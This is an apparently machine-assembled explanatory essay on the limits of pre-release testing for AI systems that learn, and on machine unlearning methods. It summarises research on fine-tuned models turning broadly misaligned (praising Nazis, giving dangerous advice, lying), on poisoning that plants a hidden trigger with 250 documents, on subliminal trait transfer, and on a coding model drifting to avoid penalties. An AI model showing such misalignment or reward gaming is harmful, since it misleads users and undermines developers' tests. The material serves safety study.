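# Why testing before release is not enough for AI systems that learn, and what machine unlearning can repair

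## What does testing before release take for granted?

Pre-release testing covers every evaluation by a developer or outside assessor before users receive a system. Car parts, drones, weighing scales and accounting software all undergo some form of it, and buyers rely on the results for years afterwards. This arrangement suits AI systems that learn from data less well. Their behaviour comes from training on large collections of examples rather than being written out line by line. When that behaviour is faulty, developers usually train the system again on different examples, which can also change behaviour they wanted to keep. Machine unlearning is a family of methods with a narrower aim, which is to remove the effect of particular training data from an existing model. Whether these methods can make up for the limits of testing depends on the assumptions behind a test result.

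### What a certificate rests on

Test results for a few items can apply to thousands of untested ones when all of them are alike in the respects that matter. For example, *Regulation (EU) No 109/2011* (2011) covers devices that reduce the spray lorries throw up on wet roads. Every device sold with the approval mark must conform to the approved type, and the authority that issued the approval keeps one sample. If anyone doubts a device on the market, the authority can compare it with the sample and the certificate.

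British rules for drones, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *PART 8* (2020), work the same way. An approved body examines the design documents and specimens representative of planned production, and the manufacturer must then keep its output in line with the approved type. Any design change that may affect safety requirements needs additional approval, which is annexed to the original certificate. That approval can concentrate on the change because engineers can identify which part changed and what it does.

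If a specimen fails during testing because of its design, the rules for measuring instruments reproduced in Metanorma's *Selection of specimens for evaluation* require the applicant to make the same modification to all the specimens supplied. Those that shared the defect then go back for testing.

Software developers use regression tests, which means they rerun the tests a program has already passed after each change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Suppose a programmer fixes a function that charges the wrong tax on books in an online shop. She reruns the old tests for invoices and refunds, but she can reasonably skip the login page, since its code hasn't changed and never calls the tax function. Ordinary software can still fail in unexpected ways, but the programmer can usually trace the failure to a line of code.

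Testing before release assumes that the product on sale matches the tested sample and that the world will go on resembling the test conditions. Either assumption can fail. A committee draft from OIML, the international body for legal metrology (the regulation of measuring instruments), warns that software is easy to modify, often without breaking a physical seal, which weakens the link between the tested sample and the instrument on sale. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) cites the grocery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting substitutes for missing products fell from 93% accuracy to 61% in March 2020 as shoppers changed their habits at the start of the pandemic. Test results can therefore become outdated even if the system does not change, and systems that learn add further problems.

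### How a learned system is made

A learned system, or model, turns inputs into outputs using numbers called weights, which determine its behaviour. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual rule for doing this is gradient descent.

A model with a single weight might estimate delivery times in minutes by multiplying the distance in kilometres by that weight, which starts at 2. The first training record is a 3-kilometre trip that took 12 minutes. The model estimates 6 minutes, which is 6 minutes too short, so the squared error, a common choice of loss, is 36. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, which is −36 here, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises from 2 to 2.36, and the estimate for the same trip rises to about 7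 minutes.

The next record is for a 2-kilometre trip that took 8 minutes, but a clerk typed 80. The same rule now gives a slope of about −301 and raises the weight to 5.37. The estimate for a 10-kilometre trip, a distance in neither record, rises from about 24 minutes to about 54. The finished model contains only the weight, 5.37, and not the mistyped 80.

Large language models have billions of weights or more and are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to what came next. Then, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called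 checkpoints, and one of these becomes the version that users get.

The delivery example illustrates most of the terms used in machine unlearning. The mistyped record is the forget set, the training data whose effect somebody wants to remove. The other records are the retain set. Retraining from scratch means training a new model on the retain set alone, which here gives a weight of 2.36 again. Retraining takes very little computation with two records but a great deal with a large language model, so machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the effect of the forget set without full retraining.

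A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it. In continual learning, the system keeps learning after release, so its experience in use changes its later behaviour. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the difference by treating a system's answer to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state. If z permanently keeps its release value, every copy has the same distribution of answers to the same question every day, but if z changes with experience, that distribution may differ between copies and over time.

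Pacchiardi and colleagues use "frozen" in a stricter sense than the one above, because their z includes the current conversation and any saved notes as well as the weights. This matters in practice because a system can learn even when its model's weights are frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that do this by drawing on stored feedback from earlier work. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new releases or one-off fine-tuning as continual learning, since a developer or user makes those changes deliberately.

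### The argument, premise by premise

Parts of the case against relying on pre-release testing have been around for some time. Fazl Barez (2026), writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a compact version in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The steps below set out that argument and extend it to cover repairs between versions.

1. **A test speaks only for the system that the testers had in front of them.** A government institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report. The report is useful to the public because the same model then goes on sale.

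2. **Developers repair faults in a learned system mainly through its data and its training.** There is seldom a faulty line to correct. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a typical case from the coding tool Cursor. Their training process threw away examples in which the model, Composer, had made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader. A broken call therefore never earned a penalty, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers' remedy was to keep those examples and count them as bad ones.

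3. **Nobody can reliably cut one example's effect out of the finished weights.** If a system looks up a harmful document, its operator can delete the document. Once training has absorbed the content, there is no such item to delete, and every later training step has started from weights that the bad example had already moved.

4. **Changed training shifts other behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.** The weights that hold a new lesson also hold the old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the extreme case, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model knew before. The habit of refusing dangerous requests sits in those same weights.

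5. **So each repair yields a new system that needs new tests, and a system that learns in use never stops becoming one.**

The opening premise is almost self-evident, and the one about repair describes practice fairly as long as it keeps the word "mainly". The argument depends most on the claims about cutting out examples and about unpredictable side effects. If developers could predict exactly which behaviour a round of training would change, they could test that behaviour and leave the rest alone, as the programmer left the login page alone, and learned systems would be ordinary products made in an unusual way. Clean removal of a bad example would help less than it might seem. Developers would know which model the repair should produce, the one that would have existed without the bad data, but that model would still differ from the one the testers saw and would have to be tested.

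Some of the evidence that learning changes AI systems unpredictably comes from people who assess them. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, including engineers, auditors and researchers, between August and November 2022. The interviewees reported that an assessor cannot foresee which data points will change a system, and that data expected to matter a lot may hardly matter. One senior data scientist spoke of the risk of a system "becoming biased along the journey". The interviewees said that the whole system very often needs reassessment after a round of learning, because checking a part of it does not reveal what the new data did. By contrast, the developers of a conventional cloud service know what they meant to change and have tested the update before it goes live. The interviewees were reporting experience, not measurements, and they spoke before the spread of today's language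 models. Still, they named fear of unpredictable changes as a main reason why organisations typically avoid retraining.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path. It takes a planner already in service, updates it on real driving logs one group of traffic situations at a time, and scores the same checkpoints in two ways. Open-loop scoring compares the planned path with a recorded drive, while closed-loop scoring lets the planner steer and scores what happens. For one planner, PlanTF, the final updated model ranked above the deployed one on open-loop error in half of the main runs, but ranked below it on every closed-loop score. A developer who ran only the open-loop test could easily have released a worse planner, believing it was an improvement. On this evidence, developers need to retest a planner after updating it, and they need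 to use the right kind of test.

### A weak form and a strong form

The conclusion could mean that developers must retest every new version or, more strongly, that no test result stays valid. These two claims are easy to confuse.

The weak form is less radical than it sounds, because the drone rules already require approval for significant changes. Learned systems differ in how much needs retesting. Developers rightly rerun old tests on new checkpoints. But when a programmer changes a tax function and the old tests pass, we can be confident about untested behaviour because most of the code is the same. After a round of training that adjusts weights throughout the model, there is no unchanged part to justify that confidence, so passing the old tests shows only that the tested behaviours have survived.

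The strong form applies only to systems that change without a new release to test. Most leading models do not change this way. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated version ships under a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise offers snapshots that lock in a version to keep behaviour consistent. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post otherwise worried about the subject, says the ability "largely doesn't exist yet in LLMs" (large language models). According to Lawfare, this is because researchers have worked on it for years without making it robust enough to build in. For a model with frozen weights and no memory, then, a result about its behaviour under given conditions holds until the next version. The strong form does apply to systems with lasting memory and to those whose weights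 change during use.

A test result can still be true after the system has changed. For example, a model might spend six months learning a team's coding style and still refuse to write malware as firmly as it did on its first day. But the testers can no longer assume this unless someone can put a limit on how far the model's behaviour may have moved.

Composer is a borderline case. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, check the result for regressions and release it. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer still fits the weak form because each checkpoint is tested before release, but it changes so quickly that a week-long outside assessment could describe a model more than thirty versions old. The tests also did not catch every problem. At one point Composer drifted towards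 asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. The developers found this through monitoring and changed the reward.

More systems may move in this direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls today's periodic retraining "train-then-fix" and argues for learners that decide for themselves when to update. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that continual learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. If they are right, the strong form will apply to a larger share of the systems people use.

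### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Developers can also change how an AI system behaves without training the model. They can add filters that block certain requests or answers, rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or correct a document it consults. None of these requires removing an example from the weights, and an operator can withdraw a bad filter or restore yesterday's instructions in minutes. In that respect, they resemble the replaceable parts of an ordinary product.

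Instructions and filters have limits too. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes a familiar cycle in which somebody patches the instructions, closes the complaint, and later meets the same class of mistake again. A filter also leaves the fault in the model, where a request that gets past the filter can still trigger it. Users interact with the whole system, of which the weights are one part. Anthropic notes that its request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's weights stay fixed, and that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A tester who wants the result to describe what users get therefore has to record the filters and instructions along with the model's name.

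## Why can a bad example not simply be deleted from a trained model?

In the delivery example, the mistyped record was the last one the model learned from. A developer who had logged the change it caused, from 2.36 to 5.37, could subtract 3.01 and recover exactly the weight that retraining gives. In a real training run, thousands of further steps usually follow the bad record, so the same subtraction gives the wrong weights.

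### One faulty example, then two good ones

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0. Each training example supplies a target, and each step moves w halfway towards it. The targets are 10, 2 and 4, and the 10 is a mistake. The table shows two runs, one with the faulty example and one without it.

| Target | w with the faulty example | w without it | Gap between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
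| 10 (faulty) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The obvious repair, subtracting the faulty update from the finished weight, triples the error. The logged update is +5, and subtracting it gives a weight of −1.25, but the correct weight is 2.5.

Subtracting the bad example's original effect of 5 fails because the example also changed the later updates. The target of 2 lowered the weight by 1.5, when it would otherwise have raised it by 1. The target of 4 then raised it by 0.25 instead of 1.5. At each of these steps, the runs with and without the bad example both move halfway to the same target, which halves the gap between them, so the remaining effect is 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The good examples had already undone the other 3.75, and subtracting the full 5 undoes that part a second time.

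If the faulty target comes last, the weight goes to 1, then 2.5, then 6.25. The faulty update is now 3.75, and subtracting it gives 2.5, the correct weight without the bad record. The same record therefore shifts the final weight by 1.25 when it comes first and by 3.75 when it comes last.

A developer who understood all this could subtract 1.25 instead of 5. She can work that out because the shrinking factor is 0.5 at every step, whatever the weight is. For a real network, she would need to calculate the equivalent of 0.5 × 0.5 across thousands of steps and millions of weights.

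### Subtracting updates from real networks

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) tried removing examples from ResNet18, an image classifier, by subtraction. During training, they logged which examples went into each batch (the group of examples used for a single update) and how each batch changed the weights. To remove an example, they subtracted the weight changes made by every batch that contained it. This also removes whatever the model learned from the good examples in those batches.

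Subtracting a batch's update from a trained model does not give the same result as retraining without that batch. If a model learns from batches b0, b1 and b2 and someone then subtracts the update from b1, the update from b2 still depends on b1 because it was computed after the model had learned from b1. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives this reason for calling the method's guarantees approximate.

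When Graves and colleagues removed 1% of the batches or fewer, accuracy stayed close to its earlier level. It fell quickly as they removed more, although a little further training restored it. They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attack identified 97% of the target records before the subtraction and none afterwards, but they warn that such attacks do not measure how much information a model has kept. Similarly, the weight of −1.25 in the one-weight example is wrong even though it shows no sign of a pull towards 10.

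They also left the old updates in place and continued training without the unwanted data. After ten more passes through the training set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the model still recognised roughly 40% of the data it was supposed to forget. Real networks can evidently retain what they have learned for much longer than the one-weight model, which lost three-quarters of the faulty update's effect in two steps.

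### From one weight to a whole network

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) works out what replaces the factor of 0.5 in a network. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on batches. The paper compares the actual training run with an imagined one that starts from the same weights and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves out one example.

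The two runs are identical until they reach that example. Their weights then differ by the learning rate (the step size) times the example's gradient, divided by the number of examples in the batch. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight.

At the next step, both runs use the same batch again, but they start from slightly different weights and so get slightly different slopes. To find the difference, we need to know how each slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian, written H, is a table of exactly this. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves. Multiplying the Hessian by the gap gives approximately the difference in slopes. Each run then moves against its own slope, so:

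new gap ≈ gap − learning rate × H × gap = (I − learning rate × H) × gap

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Every later step multiplies the gap by another such matrix, each with its own Hessian:

final gap ≈ (I − learning rate × H at the last step) × … × (I − learning rate × H at the next step) × first gap

The one-weight example is the simplest case. The squared error (w − target)² has a curvature of 2 everywhere, and moving halfway to the target means a learning rate of 0.25, so the factor is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If training uses the same example several times, Hara and colleagues add up the effects of each use. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) uses the same recursion to estimate the correction a finished model needs.

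The matrices can spread a change from one weight to another. Suppose a bad example changes weight A but not weight B. If the Hessian entry linking A and B is not zero, the change in A alters the gradient for B at the next step, so B changes too. After a few steps, the example may have affected weights that its own gradient did not change.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that later training wipes out an example's effect along directions where the loss curves steeply but preserves it where the loss is nearly flat. With a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, a curvature of 5 halves the effect at each step, leaving about 0.1% of it after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 37% remains after a thousand steps. Where the curvature is negative, which can happen partway through training, the effect grows.

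### The cost of following the effect

The Hessian of a small language model with 86 million weights has about 7 quadrillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take roughly 30 petabytes, and the Hessian changes at every training step.

Hara and colleagues avoid building the table. They need only the Hessian multiplied by one list of numbers, and software can compute that product directly with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. But their method requires the weights from each step, which training normally overwrites. Storing them all for a 30,000-step run of the same small model would take about 10 terabytes.

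The calculation also has to go through every later batch again. Carrying the gap to the end of the run takes about as much computation as retraining from the point where the bad example was used, but the product of matrices gives only an estimate of the model that retraining would produce.

The same mathematics is more useful when it works backwards from one output of the finished model, because a single pass then estimates how much every training example affected that output. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done this exactly on a network with more than 300,000 weights. A year later, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did it for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, although the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. Their method saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps in between. For each output examined,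 it takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. This can help a developer find the examples behind a fault, but she still has to repair the model.

### Why the answer is only an estimate

The Hessian describes how slopes change very close to the current weights. In the one-weight example, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the answer is exact. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the product gives only a first-order estimate, which treats a curved relationship as a straight line. Each step adds a small error that later steps carry forward.

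Hara and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error. For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, the bound is fixed. For losses like those of deep networks, it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the bound is of little use for a long run.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors by rerunning training with a single example left out of one update. They compared the true and estimated effects using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the correlation was 0.67 at their lowest learning rate but 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher. In tests on small image classifiers, the estimates also got worse as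 more training followed the example.

They found another source of error in AdamW, which developers commonly use in place of plain gradient descent. AdamW updates the weights using running averages of past gradients, so a bad example's gradient continues to affect the weights directly for some time. For GPT-2, an older language model, accounting for this raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate.

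The estimates can be very accurate under good conditions. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, their predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20%. The method also requires smooth training, in which a slight change to an example's importance has a proportionately slight effect, and many standard training routines are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot account for anything the model learned in those steps.

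In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to complete training runs of small language models, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-weight model, the derivative that they carried backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, even 0.4% growth per step multiplies a number by about 10^53, and the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 3 × 10^38. Almost 45% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting the growth fixed this, but the scores then predicted the results of retraining barely better than chance, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 across two runs. The method worked over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99.

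These results are consistent with those of Ilyas and Engstrom, who mostly studied shorter runs and fine-tuning. A developer can estimate the effect of a recent example with some confidence, but has much less evidence about the effect of an example from early in a long pretraining run.

She also cannot rehearse the removal on a different run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs that differed in their random seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule for updating weights). The rankings were barely correlated across runs, at 0.09 or less. Broad patterns carried over, such as which kinds of arithmetic text had the strongest effects, but how much a particular block mattered depended on the run.

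Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unrolling SGD* that training twice from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, can produce different final weights because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. There is therefore no single correct set of weights for "the model without the bad example", so exact unlearning has to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

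### Models that can forget exactly

Some models don't depend on the order of their training data, and deleting an example from them is easy. In 2015, Cao and Yang named the field in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* and showed how to delete examples from models built from sums.

One of their examples is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that works by counting. Imagine a spam filter trained on 100 spam emails, 40 of which contain the word "invoice". The filter estimates the chance of seeing "invoice" in spam as 40/100. If one of those 40 emails turns out to be a genuine bill, the developer can make the filter forget it by subtracting 1 from both counts. This gives 39/99, exactly what she would have got by training without that email. She doesn't need to correct anything else, because no other email's contribution depended on it.

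Cao and Yang's general method is to rewrite a learning algorithm so that it uses the training data only through a small number of sums, and save those sums with the model. To forget an example, they subtract its part from each sum and recompute the model. They tried this on a version of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, using a large collection of malware samples from Huawei. Retraining took a day and two hours, while unlearning took 987 milliseconds, about 95,000 times faster. Supporting unlearning took 21 lines of code, and in their tests the unlearned detector gave the same predictions as the retrained one.

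The speed-up varied a lot. For LensKit, a recommendation system, it was less than sevenfold. A malicious-PDF detector showed no speed-up because its data set had only 65 files and starting the program took most of the time.

Cao and Yang saw that when an algorithm learns step by step, as gradient descent does, changing one step to forget an example may change all the later ones. They addressed this by removing the example's part from the final calculation and resuming training from there. This works when training always ends in the same place. In the one-weight example, if we kept training on 2 and 4 in turn, the gap left by the faulty 10 would halve each time until it was too small to measure.

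Training a deep network can usually end at many different sets of weights, and developers often stop before reaching any of them. Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the resumed run matched one that retraining could have produced from some permitted starting point. If a network starts from random weights, almost any resumed run would pass this test, because the weights left by a faulty run could in principle have been drawn at random, however unlikely that is. The modern definition of exact unlearning rules this out by comparing probabilities.

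Researchers were removing examples from trained models before the term "machine unlearning" was in use. Cauwenberghs and Poggio (2000), in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, did this for support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. Their algorithm adds examples one at a time and adjusts the solution so that it stays optimal for all the data so far. The same procedure can be reversed to remove an example, which they called "decremental unlearning". Only examples on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the boundary, so removing any other example leaves the boundary unchanged.

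Cauwenberghs and Poggio left out each training example in turn to measure how well a classifier would handle examples it had not seen. Although they weren't thinking about privacy or faulty data, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counts their paper as early work on unlearning. The method works because a support vector machine's solution depends on which examples are in the training set, not on the steps training took to reach it.

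### When the effect has already spread to other data

Even a perfect repair to one model may leave the effect of a bad example elsewhere. Cao and Yang use the word "lineage" for everything that computers derive from a piece of data. One of their lab members lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search from his history.

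This lineage extends to other models when a model's output becomes training data. Developers train models on text that other models produced, and they train small models to imitate the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation. Suppose a second one-weight model is trained on the first. It starts at 0 and takes two steps, each covering half the remaining distance to the first model's finished weight of 3.75, and ends at about 2.81. If the first model had been trained without the faulty 10, its weight would have been 2.5, and the second model would have ended at about 1.88.

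The second model's developer won't find the number 10 in her data, and if she retrains from scratch on the same data, she will get 2.81 again. To fix the problem, she has to add everything the faulty model wrote to the forget set and have a clean model write it again. If the data came from another company, she also needs that company's records. A language model may pass on much less of a fault, depending on what it writes, so developers would have to measure the effect in each case.

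The same thing can happen through users' reactions, such as those that Cursor trains Composer on. If a bad example changed an earlier version's suggestions, it may also have changed users' reactions to them, which stay in the training data after someone deletes the example.

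## How far does behaviour move when the training data change?

Developers can measure the effect of a change in the training data even when they cannot calculate it in advance. They train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two, including on tasks unrelated to the change. Researchers have made many such comparisons, mostly with small models or with fine-tuning, because each one requires at least one extra training run.

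### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

The claim that changed data have wide effects is older than today's language models. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described the maintenance problems that learned systems caused at Google, including one they named CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so if the values of one input change, training may give new weights to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues also applied the principle to the selection of training data and to training settings.

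We can see this in the delivery-time model by giving it a second weight. The model now multiplies the kilometres by one weight and the number of traffic lights on the route by another, then adds the results. It learns from two trips. One covered 2 kilometres with one light and took 9 minutes, and the other covered 4 kilometres with three lights and took 19. Only weights of 4 for distance and 1 for lights fit both. Then a clerk discovers that the shorter trip was 3 kilometres long. The weights that fit are now 1.6 for distance and 4.2 for lights. Correcting that one distance has more than quadrupled the weight for lights and cut the estimate for a 10-kilometre trip without lights from 40 minutes to 16.

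Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adapted to errors in a badly calibrated signal from another system. If the team running that system corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model may get worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest using separate models where a problem divides naturally, and using tools that show how predictions have changed for different groups of cases.

They were writing from experience and reported no experiment. CACE also leaves open how many behaviours will change and by how much, which matters to someone deciding what to retest.

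### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answers coding requests with insecure code. The users in these examples never ask for insecure code, and the assistant never warns them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). After this training, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

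According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, and it did not appear after training on secure code. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code paired with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour then largely disappeared, although the text was nearly identical, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. A reviewer who read only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

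*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a later study, reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

Small features of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

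A single score can hide much of this variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a developer who watches only the overall rate may not notice that one fault has replaced another.

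### When the repair hides the fault

Dubiński and colleagues tried a natural remedy, adding good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. This appeared to work on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

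The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, a format that resembled the coding examples. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. A model trained on as little as 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers.

The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

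They also trained the model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the order a developer would follow after discovering a fault. The model could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from coding. In the security-course version, GPT-4.1 also showed significant misalignment when the test prompts resembled its training prompts.

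Adding more bad data did not always make the models behave worse. For one question, in which the user offers to grant the model a wish, the rate of misaligned answers rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures to check this, and random variation did not explain it. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that halving the bad data halves every bad effect.

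### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could see that something was wrong with the data in the insecure-code experiment, but not in a case that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the experiment works. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on the teacher's output, which never mentions cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

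Cloud and colleagues found this subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Other researchers have since found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), so a single page of numbers generated by another model is unlikely to have much effect.

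Researchers disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all the weights have less to worry about.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a different account, based on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Student models trained on the output of a steered teacher model always learned the teacher's vector, whether or not the trait appeared in their answers. Testing only the answers would have missed some of these changes.

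Hidden preferences in training data can have a large effect on behaviour. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used training data with a concealed preference for pandas. After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed the preference 63.4% of the time. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings did not detect it. A method based on how the model responded to the data before fine-tuning predicted a rise, but only to 23.2%.

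Subliminal learning makes faults copied from another model harder to deal with. These experiments suggest that, at least in some conditions, a developer would have to discard all of the faulty model's output, not just the passages that show the fault.

### How little data it can take

A few bad documents can change how a language model behaves even when good ones vastly outnumber them. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In models of every size tested, 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden fault that made the model write gibberish after a particular phrase but behave normally otherwise.

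The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the outcome had depended on the share of bad data, the largest models would have needed about 5,000 planted documents. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. But 100 documents did not work reliably at any model size.

The experiment used documents designed to have an effect, so ordinary mistakes may well do less. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the fault. Still, the experiment is good evidence against judging a data change by its size alone.

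### Taking data out

Developers often respond to a problem by removing data, and this has side effects too. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied 50,000 small photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. They measured how exposed each one was to a membership inference attack, the kind of test that Graves and colleagues ran. The most exposed photographs tended to be unusual or mislabelled. Carlini and colleagues then removed the 5,000 most exposed, trained new models on the other 45,000, and ran the attack again.

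The attack was set so that it wrongly labelled one photograph in 10,000 as training data. Before the removal, it correctly identified 1.5% of all the training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were going to stay. After the removal, the rate for those 45,000 rose to 0.6%, whereas it would have stayed at 0.1% if the removal had not affected them.

This happens because a photograph is unusual only in comparison with the others. Suppose a collection contains eleven pictures of hairless cats, and someone removes the ten strangest. The last one now has nothing like it in the collection, so the model has to memorise it. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that the effect is local. For each of the ten photographs whose exposure had risen most, excluding duplicates, removing 25 well-chosen pictures caused more than half the rise that removing all 5,000 had caused.

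A later survey, *SoK* (2023), concludes that how much a model memorises about one record generally depends on the other records. So if a company uses machine unlearning to remove many users' data at their request, it may expose someone who made no such request. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker could request specific deletions to expose a particular person.

The same experiments also contain evidence against CACE. When the researchers removed 5,000 random photographs, the attack's success barely changed. Removing the exposed photographs lowered the new models' accuracy by at most two percentage points. The choice of photographs mattered far more than their number in these small image classifiers, but a language model might behave differently.

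### The same data and a different seed

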